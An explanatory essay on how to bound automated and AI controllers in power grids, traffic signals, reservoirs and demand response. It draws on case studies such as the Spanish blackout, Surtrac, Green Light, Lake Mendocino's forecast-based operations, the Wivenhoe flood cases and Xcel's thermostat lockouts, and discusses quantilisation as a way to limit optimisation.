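A ride-through rule specifies how far voltage or frequency may depart from normal, and for how long, before a device may disconnect. During brief drops like those in Virginia, protecting the owner's equipment need not conflict with supporting the grid, because a data centre can run on its batteries for a fraction of a second and return automatically when the voltage recovers. The speed of that return also needs a limit, because a gigawatt of demand reappearing at once also disturbs the grid. NERC therefore advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect.

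Limits are harder to set for longer or more severe disturbances, because a device that stays connected may be damaged, and a damaged generator cannot help restore the grid. Each device's limit should therefore depend on what it can withstand. Several Spanish generators seem to have used the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support, which provided less than the grid rules called for.

Limits also need to operate in the right order. As the voltage rises, equipment that can lower it should act first and automatically, and disconnection should follow only after a delay, shortly before damage would occur. In Spain, some of this equipment was missing and some was operated manually, and the permitted voltage range extended almost to the disconnection point. In Virginia in 2024, leaving more time between attempts to reconnect the line, or having the data centres tolerate more voltage drops,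 would probably have kept most of the load connected. A data centre's owner cannot work out the right settings alone, because they depend on how the utility has set its lines.

Engineers often design a device to enter a safe state when something goes wrong, and for a single device that state is usually "off". Whether "off" is also safe for the grid depends on what else is switching off at the same time. On 28 April, the opening of the lines to France protected the rest of Europe, which could operate without the failing Iberian grid. But Spain's grid could not keep running as its solar plants disconnected, because it was losing their reactive power as well as their electricity.

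Some equipment can help the grid more by continuing to control voltage than by disconnecting. The panel recommended investigating whether direct-current links could keep controlling voltage after they stop transmitting power. A solar plant with suitable electronics could reduce its output while continuing to absorb reactive power.

An AI controller's fallback could cause the same problem. Suppose a company installs its controller on 500 large batteries, each supplying 4 MW to the grid, and each battery shuts down when its sensor readings fall outside the range in the training data. A test at one site would show a harmless loss of 4 MW. A grid disturbance could push the readings out of range at all 500 sites at once and remove 2,000 MW, about as much as Spain lost in the three large disconnections before its grid collapsed. The company and the grid operator would have to test the fallback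 across the whole fleet, and some batteries might need to hold their last safe output while others reduced theirs gradually.

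## Traffic signals: choosing and bounding the objective

Traffic lights, unlike grid batteries, can usually stop working safely. They can flash red in every direction, which American drivers treat as an all-way stop. This is slow but far better than two conflicting greens. Engineers have also set minimum timings that no signal optimiser may shorten. Like a railway's protection systems, these limits help prevent collisions but don't determine who has to wait.

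### The timings an optimiser may not shorten

Every green has a minimum length, so that drivers have time to react and move off. The clearance intervals that follow are a yellow light and, often, a second or two of red in every direction so that the last vehicles can leave the junction. An optimiser that counted only delay would have a reason to shorten both the minimum green and the clearance intervals. At a junction that goes through four greens every 90 seconds, taking one second off each yellow would free more than 4% of the cycle for moving traffic.

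The Delaware Administrative Code prohibits varying the length of the yellow light from one cycle to the next within the same timing plan. With limited exceptions, it also prohibits a controller from shortening or skipping the all-red interval. The US Federal Highway Administration credits well-timed yellow lights with reducing red-light running by 36–50% and crashes by 8–14%.

Pedestrians need much more time than this. Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), a chapter of California's manual for signs and signals, sets out how engineers should calculate it. On a road 70 feet (21 metres) wide, someone who steps off the kerb just as the walk signal ends needs 20 seconds to cross at the usual design speed of 3.5 feet per second. The walk signal should normally last seven seconds, so the whole crossing phase takes 27 seconds.

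A slower person, walking at 3.0 feet per second, needs about 23 seconds to cross. If that person stepped off just as the walk signal ended, they would be 10 feet from the far kerb when the 20 seconds ran out. The manual's test for slower walkers therefore assumes that they start as soon as the walk signal appears. Where there is no push button, it also assumes that they start six feet behind the kerb, which raises the time needed to 25 seconds. The 27-second crossing passes this test, but it would fail with a four-second walk signal, which engineers may use where few people cross. Caltrans advises engineers to consider a speed of 2.8 feet per second where older or disabled people routinely cross. This gives 25 seconds after the walk signal ends and 32 in total.

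Only some of these figures are binding. California requires a steady "don't walk" signal for at least two seconds before conflicting traffic may move, but the walking speeds and the seven-second walk signal are guidance that engineers may depart from. A city that installs an optimiser has to turn that guidance into hard constraints itself.

A rule in the Federal Register (2023) made the latest edition of the federal manual the national standard for all public roads, and states had to adopt it by 18 January 2026, according to the California Traffic Control Devices Committee's *Agenda Item Report* (2025).

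A separate device guards against conflicting greens. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City area's planning body, explains that every junction has a conflict monitor, hardware that overrides the signal controller when it detects an unsafe condition. The signals then flash. Caltrans (2026) requires the flashing to continue even if someone removes the controller, the monitor or both. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, the Texas guidance, calls for red in all directions after a malfunction. In Jefferson County, the signals flash until a technician fixes the fault.

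The monitor is a protection layer, like automatic train protection on a railway, and it has a similar weakness. Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* (2021) mentions that strong winds or accidents sometimes rotate a signal so that drivers on the wrong road see its green. The monitor would not detect this, because the electrical signals would still be correct. It also does not react if a side street stays red for ten minutes, because no two greens conflict.

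A learned controller can work within these limits fairly easily. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes one that chooses only how long each green light lasts, between a minimum and a maximum, while the order of the signals stays fixed. Because these limits apply to settings, the program can guarantee them, as in the cooling plants.

### How minimising delay starves a side street

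Suppose a busy main road crosses a quiet side street. The main road carries 1,440 cars an hour and could carry 3,600 if its light were always green. The side street carries 24. Whenever the side street gets a green light, the main road stops for 30 seconds, which also gives pedestrians time to cross it. The optimiser gives the side street a green every T seconds and chooses T to minimise the total delay of all vehicles.

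Each stop delays 20 cars on the main road by 15 seconds on average, or 300 seconds altogether. A driver on the side street waits about half the interval, T/2. The total delay in an hour, in seconds, is therefore

(3,600 / T) × 300 + 24 × (T / 2)

Total delay is smallest when T is 300 seconds, so the side street gets a green every five minutes. Its drivers wait 150 seconds on average, while those on the main road lose an average of 2.5 seconds. The program has minimised total delay correctly, since a green every two minutes would save the side street's drivers a combined 36 minutes an hour but delay the main road's drivers by a further 90.

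If the side street carried only six cars an hour, the best interval would be ten minutes. The fewer people use the street, the longer each of them waits. Pedestrians who want to cross the main road wait just as long, and the optimiser doesn't count them.

### A cap, weights for people, and a growing penalty

The table compares this objective with three alternatives. The cap limits each wait to 120 seconds. The version that counts people is based on 1.25 people per car and 90 pedestrians an hour crossing the main road. The growing penalty is the square of each driver's wait, so a wait of two minutes counts 16 times as much as one of 30 seconds. The last column shows the results when traffic on the main road increases by 50%.

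| What the optimiser minimises | Longest side-street wait | Average delay on the main road | Total vehicle delay per hour | Longest side-street wait with a busier main road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total vehicle delay | 300 s | 2.5 s | 120 min | 450 s |
| Total vehicle delay, with a cap | 120 s | 6.3 s | 174 min | 120 s |
| Total delay of people | 150 s | 5.0 s | 150 min | 225 s |
| Sum of squared waits | 110 s | 6.8 s | 185 min | 145 s |

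Of the three, only the cap guarantees anything to the side street. It adds less than four seconds to the average driver's delay on the main road. But it takes a quarter of the main road's green time, which limits that road to 2,700 cars an hour. If 2,800 an hour arrived, the queue would keep growing until the rush ended, and it might block the next junction. A city would need to decide beforehand whether the cap still applies in such traffic.

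Counting people halves the longest wait in this example only because the count includes pedestrians. Without them, the interval would return to 300 seconds, because cars on both roads carry the same number of people. If full buses raised the main road's average to 2.5 people per vehicle, the interval would rise from 150 to 212 seconds, even with pedestrians included. Counting people still favours the busier route, as does counting passengers instead of trains.

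The squared penalty adapts to traffic better than the cap and protects small groups better than the weights. With six cars an hour on the side street, the longest wait would be about 175 seconds, compared with 600 when the optimiser minimises total delay. But the penalty doesn't guarantee a maximum wait, and engineers would find it harder to explain to residents than a two-minute limit. A city could use the penalty for everyday control and add a cap for extreme cases.

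### Studies of fairer signal control

Researchers have tested both weights for people and growing penalties on models of real streets. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) adds a growing penalty to a controller modelled on SCOOT and SCATS, two older adaptive systems that together run more than 60,000 junctions. These systems lengthen the green for the approach that makes the fullest use of it. The penalty offsets this extra green and equals e^N − 1, where N depends on how long vehicles on the other approaches have been waiting. As the formula stands, the penalty can stop the favoured approach's green from growing but can't shorten it.

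The team simulated an afternoon rush hour at five junctions in Esslingen, Germany. With the penalty, 2.8% more vehicles got through. The longest delay fell from 878 to 852 seconds on average, a small improvement given that the figure varied by about 300 seconds between runs. The effect on average delay is unclear. It fell from 127 to 114 seconds in one set of results, but a breakdown in the same paper shows it rising slightly for drivers from both the main road and the side roads.

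The differences between the existing methods were much larger. The longest delay averaged 1,247 seconds under Max-Pressure, a well-known method that responds to current queues, and 2,677 seconds under a fixed timetable. Riehl and colleagues found that Max-Pressure strongly favoured the main road. SCOOT and SCATS avoid the worst of this bias without an explicit fairness rule, because an approach road that already has plenty of green time uses each second less fully and so gets lower priority for more.

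Most research on learned controllers ignores pedestrians. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 recent studies of learned control across several junctions and found that only two included pedestrians in the reward. Their controller minimises the number of people delayed at any moment, counting pedestrians, drivers and bus passengers equally. They tested it in a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne.

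In the rush-hour test, Zhang and colleagues' program delayed vehicles by an average of 134 seconds and pedestrians by 72. Under a fixed timetable that coordinated the greens along the street, the delays were 258 seconds for vehicles and 309 for pedestrians. One of the other learned controllers cut the pedestrian wait to 57 seconds, but it delayed vehicles by 238. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their program favours vehicles because vehicles carry far more of the people. A city that wanted shorter waits at crossings could give pedestrians a higher weight, but it would have to justify the weight it chose.

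The controller's limits matter as much as its reward. It splits a period of 30 to 70 seconds between two greens at a time, so a full round of four greens takes at most 140 seconds, and no approach waits longer than that for a green. Yellow lasts three seconds, the all-red interval two, and each green at least ten. Ten seconds may be enough for cars, but it is too short to walk across the 70-foot road, so a controller of this kind needs a longer minimum green when pedestrians are crossing.

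Better signal control can sometimes shorten waits for both pedestrians and vehicles. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a learned controller cut waits by up to 67% for pedestrians and 39% for vehicles compared with fixed-time signals. It also switched the signals more than five times as often, which makes the clearance intervals more important because someone may still be in the road at each change.

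An average can hide very long waits, so *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) measures "maximum starvation", the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. The paper concerns junctions where self-driving vehicles help to regulate the flow, and it also counts how often a built-in safety mechanism overrides a vehicle's decision to go. A city could usefully ask suppliers for both figures. A high override rate would show that the controller relies on the safety mechanism to operate safely.

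### Green Light and Surtrac

Real deployments differ in whether anyone approves the changes. Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic at a junction and suggests adjustments to the existing timings. Google Research's *Green Light* explains that the city's engineers review each recommendation and can put those they approve into effect in as little as five minutes with their usual tools. Reviewing every change is practical because the AI proposes occasional changes to a timetable and does not control the lights from second to second.

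Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (May 2025) reported that Green Light was live in 18 cities, with 114 junctions in Boston alone. Google says Green Light could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions by up to 10%. The City of Boston has published results for two junctions. At one in the North End, delay fell by 21% and unnecessary stops by 33%. At the other, Beacham Street and Maffa Way, delay fell by 24% and unnecessary stops by 34%.

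These two junctions may not be typical. Boston describes Beacham Street as one of the best performers and expects drivers there to save up to 14,000 gallons of fuel a year, compared with an average of nearly 4,000 for each recommendation. Green Light measures success by the stops it saves drivers, so a longer wait at a pedestrian crossing would not reduce its score. The engineers who approve a change would have to check for longer waits themselves. Vancouver joined in July 2026 with a pilot that runs until the end of 2027, at no cost to the city, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

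Surtrac, which Carnegie Mellon University developed in Pittsburgh, controls the lights directly. Each junction recalculates its own plan as often as once a second and sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic heading their way. As at K-water, this is too fast for a person to approve each plan, so the city has to control the program beforehand by setting its limits and priorities.

The best-known results come from the first nine junctions, where Surtrac started in 2012. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013) reports average improvements of more than 25% in travel time, speed, stops and waiting across twelve routes. A later page from the department reports 40% less vehicle waiting and 20% lower emissions. Both sets of figures describe vehicles and are more than a decade old.

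Surtrac's researchers were aware of the gap. *Coping with real world challenges in real time urban traffic control* notes that cars, buses and pedestrians have to share the right of way, and the department's later page describes a project to make the system friendlier to pedestrians. JCT Consultancy, a British traffic firm, reports that Surtrac spread to ten cities in the United States and Canada and now also optimises for pedestrians, cyclists and public transport.

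### Quantilisation: limiting how hard a program optimises

Caps, weights and penalties only work if someone foresees what the objective leaves out. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that relies less on foresight because it limits how hard the program searches. MIRI announced the idea in *New paper* (2015). Taylor's example was a program that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

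A quantiliser starts from a trusted source of options, such as the timing plans that a city's engineers would write. It ranks them by the objective, keeps the best fraction, q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often the source would produce it. If q is 1, the quantiliser imitates the source. As q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary optimiser that always picks the source's highest-scoring option.

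Discarding the rest makes each remaining option at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any kind of harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it, this means that

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the source

Suppose the engineers are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans for a junction, and one of them lets a queue back up across a railway line. The objective counts only delay, and the dangerous plan has the least. An ordinary optimiser would choose it every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans with the least delay, so it would choose the dangerous one 1% of the time. That is ten times the engineers' rate of 0.1%, which is the most the bound allows.

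*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It also asks where a trusted source would come from, which is hard to answer for a general-purpose AI. A traffic department has a better answer than most because it has years of timing plans that people have lived with. But those plans are only as good as the priorities behind them, and if they neglected pedestrians, the quantiliser's choices could too.

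*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that optimising less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. That paper is about highly capable general AI, and the loss at a junction could be small. In the side-street example, any interval between 240 and 375 seconds gives a total delay within 2.5% of the minimum, so choosing at random among good plans would add very little delay.

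For the same reason, though, a quantiliser would not protect the side street. If many of the engineers' plans had intervals of around five minutes, so would most of the best-scoring tenth. Searching less hard guards against rare plans with hidden flaws, but here the flaw is in the objective, so every plan that scores well has it. The side street would be safe only if the engineers never wrote plans that kept it waiting that long, because a quantiliser can't choose a plan that its source would not produce.

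The bound also becomes much weaker when a program makes a new choice every cycle. Suppose the engineers' method skips the side street's green at random in 5% of cycles, and skipping always gives the best score. With q = 0.1, skipping makes up half of the best tenth, so the quantiliser skips half of all cycles. A single skip is then ten times as common as under the engineers' method, but five in a row are 100,000 (10⁵) times as common. With 90-second cycles, five skips can keep a driver waiting for more than seven minutes. Such a run would happen about once in ten years under the engineers' method and about 15 times a day under the quantiliser.

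Quantilisation therefore suits Green Light's occasional changes better than Surtrac's constant ones. If a controller like Surtrac chose a whole day's plan at once, the factor of ten would apply to the entire day, but the controller could no longer respond to traffic as it arrives. A cap on waiting time would be a simpler way to prevent the long runs of skips. Even ten times a very small risk of conflicting greens is too much, so a city would still need the conflict monitor.

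## Dams: a limit that moves with the forecast

Many reservoirs need a limit on stored water that changes, unlike the minimum green time at a junction, which is the same in any weather. Operators need empty space to hold back a flood, but they also need stored water to supply a city through a dry summer. They must decide how much space to keep empty before anyone knows whether the next month will be wet or dry.

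Dam operators have traditionally used a rule curve, which sets the most water that a reservoir may normally hold on each date. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) describes the curve for Lake Mendocino, a reservoir that the US Army Corps of Engineers owns in northern California. From November to the end of February, the lake could hold up to 68,400 acre-feet, or about 84 million cubic metres. The limit then rose to 111,000 acre-feet by 10 May and came down again in October. Whenever a storm pushed the lake above the curve, the Corps released the excess as soon as it safely could. When the lake was below the curve, the local supplier, Sonoma Water, decided how much to release.

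A rule curve is easy to check, but the date is a poor predictor of the weather. The Corps drew up this one in the 1950s from historical weather patterns, and it did not use forecasts. Most of the region's heavy rain comes from a few atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air from the Pacific, so a winter with few of them brings drought. In December 2012 storms filled the lake above the curve, and the Corps released the extra water. Very little rain followed, and storage fell steeply over the next two years. The lake was less able to make up the loss than before, because the water it received from the neighbouring Eel River had dropped by 56% since 2006.

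### Seven years of trials at Lake Mendocino

A committee of researchers and federal, state and local agencies proposed keeping some of this water when the forecast was dry. The Corps allowed it in stages.

| Period | Extra winter storage (acre-feet) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2017–18 | 5,825 | A minor departure from the manual, with no formal role for the new forecasting tools |
| Winter 2018–19 | 11,650 | A trial of the forecasting tools, with the Corps deciding each release |
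| Winter 2019–20 | 11,650 | The same, but the Corps could also draw the lake below the curve before a flood if Sonoma Water agreed |
| Until autumn 2025 | 11,650 | Further temporary permission |
| From October 2025 | 11,650 | A permanent rule, used at the Corps' discretion |

The larger amount would supply about 97,000 people for a year, according to Coleman (2019).

The first winter with the forecasting tools, 2018–19, was wet, and the operators lowered the lake before storms in January and February. In late February an atmospheric river stalled over the basin. The forecasts had not predicted the stall, so the operators had less warning than usual, but they still managed the lake safely. By early April storage was back on the old curve, and the trial had saved no water.

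The next winter was the third driest in 127 years. At the end of it, the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more water than it would have under the old rules. According to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, this extra water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

The agencies signed the revised manual on 22 October 2025, according to UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Northern California Reservoir*. Sonoma Water puts the gain in the first year at 20%. In April 2026 the lake held 84,000 acre-feet, and an engineer at the agency told The Ukiah Daily Journal (*Less rain, more storage*, 2026) that it would otherwise have held less than 68,000. These gains are measured against estimates of what the old rules would have left in the lake, and the figures come largely from the organisations that ran the project. The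 2020 figure is still easy to believe, because about 5,000 acre-feet arrived from the Eel River during a February with no rain, and operators following the old manual would have released that water to the sea.

Folsom Lake, near Sacramento, worked this way before Lake Mendocino did. Its flood rules already included forecasts by January 2020, according to *Forecast-Informed Flood Management* (Field, 2020).

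### How the risk curve sets a release

The decision method treats the flood limit as a chance constraint. It uses an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one way the next 15 days might turn out. Jasperse and colleagues set out the steps:

1. For each forecast, the program adds the predicted inflow to the water already in the lake, assuming that the dam releases nothing.
2. At each point in the 15 days, it counts the share of forecasts in which the lake rises above 111,000 acre-feet.
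3. It compares that share with a risk curve, which gives the largest acceptable share for each point.
4. If the share is too large, it finds the release that would bring it down to the accepted level. The release must also respect hard constraints, such as how fast the flow may change and how much water the river's fish need.

In symbols, the condition is

n(t) / N ≤ r(t)

where N is the number of forecasts, n(t) is the number that put the lake above the threshold at time t, and r(t) is the accepted risk.

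Suppose the lake holds 80,000 acre-feet, so it has room for 31,000 more. Ten forecasts put the inflow over the next five days at 6,000, 8,000, 9,000, 11,000, 14,000, 18,000, 22,000, 27,000, 34,000 and 40,000 acre-feet. With no release, the two wettest forecasts would take the lake over the threshold. (These figures are invented.)

| Accepted risk on day five | Release needed by then | Storage if the wettest forecast is right | Storage if the driest is right |
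|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 120,000 | 86,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 117,000 | 83,000 |
| 0% | 9,000 | 111,000 | 77,000 |

The accepted risk therefore determines how much water the operator gives up for safety. But a chance constraint does not restrict how far the lake can rise above its limit. At an accepted risk of 10%, the wettest forecast would still take the lake 500 acre-feet above the crest of its emergency spillway, where water flows out uncontrolled.

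Ten forecasts are also too few to measure a small risk. If the true chance of crossing the threshold were 10%, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten forecasts crossed it. New forecasts each day help, and an operator can reasonably accept more risk twelve days ahead than two days ahead because there is still time to act. But releasing 11,650 acre-feet at a steady 2,000 cubic feet per second would take almost three days, so a storm that appeared in the forecasts only a day ahead would arrive before the operators had finished.

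### A fixed cap around the forecast

The original version of the method had no rule curve. The Corps did not consider it viable without a fixed bound, and the dam's operators were not confident enough to use it. The trials used a hybrid that kept the risk curve but capped midwinter storage at 80,050 acre-feet. Above that level, the operators had to release water regardless of the forecast.

Jasperse and colleagues simulated four plans under the weather of 1985 to 2017 and under larger floods, which forecasters had created by scaling up four real storms. The table compares each plan with the old rules.

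| Plan | Median storage on 10 May | Uncontrolled spill, 200-year flood | Uncontrolled spill, 500-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk curve alone | +27% | −60% | −28% |
| Risk curve with a cap | +15% | −78% | −55% |
| The same, refilling from 15 February | +20% | −79% | −56% |
| Single five-day forecast | +18% | −59% | −30% |

The cap reduces water storage somewhat but makes extreme floods considerably less severe at the dam. All four plans handle those floods better than the old curve does, partly because they can lower the lake below the curve when a large storm is approaching. Expected flood damage along the river downstream falls by only 2% at most, because Lake Mendocino and a second reservoir, Lake Sonoma, catch water from only about 15% of the basin.

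The committee recommended the third plan. The Corps' draft environmental assessment of July 2025 instead based the extra storage on a single five-day forecast, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*. In the version that Jasperse and colleagues tested, the limit is normally 11,000 acre-feet above the old curve. It returns to the old curve if the forecast inflow exceeds 15,000 acre-feet, and drops to 10,000 acre-feet below the curve if the forecast exceeds 20,000. The limit rises again only after the forecast falls 3,000 acre-feet below one of these triggers, which stops the limit from jumping back and forth.

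An inspector can check such a rule with one number, but the rule doesn't account for how uncertain that number is. The ten forecasts in the example average 18,900 acre-feet. In midwinter that would put the limit back at 68,400, and the operators would have to release 11,600 acre-feet, compared with 3,000 under the risk curve at 10%. If the ten forecasts had averaged 14,000 and included one enormous storm, the five-day rule would not have accounted for the storm.

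The ensemble method is still used, but only to advise. Sonoma Water runs it at least once a day in winter and spring and sends recommended releases to the Corps, which makes the decision.

### Wivenhoe Dam and the Brisbane flood of 2011

The agencies at Lake Mendocino agreed how to use forecasts before they relied on them, whereas in Brisbane a dispute about forecasts arose after a flood and went through three courts.

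Wivenhoe Dam is on the Brisbane River, upstream of the city, with the smaller Somerset Dam above it. Both store drinking water and hold back floods. Their flood manual ranked the engineers' objectives: first keep the dams from failing, then keep water out of urban areas, then keep rural bridges open. About half of the river's catchment lies below Wivenhoe, so the engineers also had to avoid releasing water when the tributaries downstream were already high.

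Torrential rain fell in early January 2011. By 11 January the engineers had to make very large releases to protect Wivenhoe Dam, and the released water met heavy flows from the tributaries. Large areas of Brisbane and Ipswich flooded. At the peak, releases from Wivenhoe made up between 39% and 51% of the flow just upstream of the urban area.

A sporting goods shop sued on behalf of thousands of flood victims. It argued that the engineers should have released water earlier, based on forecasts of heavy rain rather than rain that had already fallen, and that they had kept the bridges open at the risk of flooding the city. The court agreed in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). It found that the manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts, and that their failures were systemic rather than reasonable mistakes made under pressure. It held the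 dam's owner, Seqwater, responsible for half of the damages, and a state-owned water company and the State of Queensland for the rest. The water company and the state later settled.

Seqwater appealed and won. In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the judges accepted that the engineers had to take forecast rain into account. They overturned the finding of negligence mainly for two other reasons:

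- The trial judge had assumed that the engineers must choose their strategy by predicting how high the lake would rise if they released nothing. The appeal judges held that the manual did not require this, and most of the findings against the engineers depended on it.
- Queensland law protects public authorities from liability unless their conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The trial judge had applied the ordinary, stricter test of reasonable care.

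The victims' expert had simulated releases that would have reduced the flooding. The NSW Court of Appeal pointed out that a reasonable alternative does not prove that the engineers acted unreasonably. Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal* reports that the victims then lost in the High Court.

### What a ranking leaves undecided

Under the ranking at Wivenhoe, if the engineers had known that they must either close a bridge or flood the city, they would have closed the bridge. But they had to choose while the rain was still a forecast. An early release might be certain to close bridges, while the city flood it was meant to avoid had perhaps a 20% chance of happening, or a 2% chance. The engineers couldn't tell from a ranking how likely a flood had to be to justify closing the bridges. An early release could also waste drinking water if the rain never came.

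A program that followed such a ranking literally, always putting dam safety first, would empty the reservoir before it considered anything else, because every extra metre of empty space makes the dam slightly safer. Each objective therefore needs a level of risk that counts as low enough for the program to move on to the next. Engineers could write the ranking as a series of chance constraints, with the smallest accepted risk for dam failure, a larger one for urban flooding and the largest for closed bridges.

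Lake Mendocino's risk curve makes such a number explicit, so people can object to it before a flood. Wivenhoe's manual let the engineers judge how much weight to give the forecasts. They could therefore respond to unforeseen events, but courts had to work out years later what the manual had required.

### When a learned model makes the forecast

Forecasts for Lake Mendocino start with physical models of the atmosphere. A forecaster chooses the model that suits the situation and adjusts its results, and a hydrologist may adjust them again before issuing the river forecast. A machine-learning model could replace some of these steps, which would change the evidence behind the release rule even though the rule itself would look the same.

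The spread of the forecasts matters most. Suppose a learned model produced ten forecasts with the same average as in the earlier example but only half the spread. The wettest would be 29,450 acre-feet instead of 40,000. None would cross the threshold, so the rule would require no release, even with an accepted risk of zero. The model could still score well on average error, because its average forecast would be no worse. A regulator would need to check separately whether events that the model gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, particularly in large storms.

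Learned models usually need little computation to run once trained, so a forecaster could produce thousands of forecasts instead of ten. This would solve the small-sample problem but would not correct a mistake that all the forecasts shared. The ten neural networks in the cooling plants shared such a mistake because they were trained on the same incomplete data.

Past floods are also harder to use as a test of a learned model. Engineers can test a physical model on the storms of 1985 to 2017. If a learned model trained on those years, good results on them would show little about how it would handle the next storm, so its developers would have to hold some years back for testing. They would have few extreme floods to divide between training and testing, because a 33-year record has only about a 15% chance of containing a flood as large as the 200-year flood.

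The Lake Mendocino project has had a mild version of this problem. Federal fisheries scientists trained a model on data from one dry year and one wet year to estimate water temperatures for salmon and trout. It performed well overall but needed improvement in some months. A flood forecast with a good overall score could still be unsafe to rely on if its weak months were those with the largest storms.

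Physical models fail in rare storms too, as the stalled storm of February 2019 showed. The simulations may not capture such failures, because forecasters made a set of forecasts to go with each scaled-up flood. The test therefore shows how the rules perform with more water, but it is weaker evidence of how wrong the forecasts would be in a storm unlike any on record. The fixed cap limits how full the lake can be when the forecast is wrong.

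### Earning a wider limit

Google could decide alone when to widen the operating range of its cooling AI, but Sonoma Water, which gains most of the extra water at Lake Mendocino, needs the Corps' permission to keep it. The Corps has been cautious. After the first trial, an analysis showed that letting the lake refill from 15 February would save the most water. The Corps' local district was reluctant to include this in the next request because forecasters had just underestimated a flood, and the committee left it out. The table of trials shows the same caution, since the permission has become longer but the extra storage has not grown since 2018.

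The trials also revealed an unwritten constraint. When the lake stays above 750 feet in spring, it cuts off a campground, and the full team had not known how much this would affect local businesses. A simulation would not have shown the problem, because the engineers had not known to include it.

A good record over seven years is much weaker evidence about floods. A flood of the size expected once in 50 years has only about a 13% chance of occurring in seven winters. The trials therefore mainly show that the method saves water in dry years and copes with ordinary storms. For rarer floods, the Corps has to rely on simulations.

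Jasperse and colleagues propose widening the limit further once forecasts reach a level of accuracy that the agencies have defined in advance, so that the agencies can't choose a convenient measure afterwards. The researchers also want the measures to reflect the operators' confidence, which is harder to verify. The measures would need to cover the largest storms separately, since average accuracy could improve through better predictions of dry weather alone.

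A new version of a forecast model may not be as accurate as the last. In 2020 the forecasters recalibrated their river model, but the operators' software kept the previous year's layout because there was no time to change it. A learned model might be retrained every year, and each version would need its own test before the operators relied on it. Results that justify permission at one reservoir may also not justify it at another. Winter rain is easier to predict in the western United States than elsewhere in the country, and Jasperse and colleagues state that their results apply only to Lake Mendocino.

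CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a page by the research centre that helped to lead the project, lists the scheme at Lake Sonoma as still temporary. The scheme has raised storage by 8%, according to Sonoma Water, and the agencies hope to revise the manual by 2030. One advantage of temporary permission is that it expires unless the Corps renews it, so the operators must keep showing that the forecasts are good enough. Under a permanent manual, the Corps would have to notice that the forecasts had become worse and stop using the extra space.

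## Cutting electricity demand: who is protected and who can refuse

Dam operators can often prepare for a storm days ahead, but grid operators who run short of electricity may have only minutes. If they can't find more generation, they have to reduce demand. A utility can do this gently, by adjusting equipment in the homes of customers who have signed up, or it can disconnect whole districts. Either way, someone has to decide beforehand which customers to protect and which can refuse.

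In Colorado in 2022, customers disputed a utility's right to lock their thermostats. In Texas in 2021, the power cuts that saved the grid also hit some facilities that supplied fuel to its power stations. Published accounts of these events don't mention AI, but a program that chose whose demand to cut would need the same limits.

### The locked thermostats in Colorado

On a hot day in August 2022, Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado households out of their thermostats for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes a home where the setting was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported that their homes reached 88°F (31°C).

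Xcel said these customers had all joined AC Rewards, a demand response programme that pays people to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. They received $100 for joining and $25 a year. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* puts the number of participants at 22,190, out of Xcel's 1.5 million customers in Colorado. Participants could normally override an adjustment, and in six years Xcel had never before stopped them. That day, a power plant unit had gone offline while air conditioners were already pushing up demand.

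Xcel Energy's 2019 terms for the same programme in Minnesota set out the exception, although Colorado's terms may have differed. Xcel could raise a thermostat's setting or switch the air conditioner off and on, typically between 3 and 7 p.m. in summer. Customers could opt out of "Voluntary Events", which had never numbered more than ten in a season, but not "Mandatory Events", which Xcel could call only after an official alert that the grid could no longer meet customers' expected needs. The terms set no maximum temperature or duration, or exemption for people with medical conditions.

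The exception was therefore narrow, but some customers didn't know about it. One told Denver7 that he understood an emergency to mean danger to life or limb, and had not signed up to lose this much control. Denver7's *Xcel may use A/C control programs more* reports that another customer said he had never enrolled. A third, who belonged to an older Xcel programme, paid $99 for a repair call because she thought her air conditioner had broken. Several said they would have accepted the adjustment if Xcel had warned them. Xcel agreed it should communicate better.

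The reports of 88°F point to a separate problem. Xcel controlled the thermostat's setting, but the room temperature also depends on the building and the air conditioner. As in the cooling plants, limiting the setting does not guarantee the outcome. Because a thermostat also measures the room temperature, it could end an event automatically if a home became too hot.

### Override, temperature caps and medical need today

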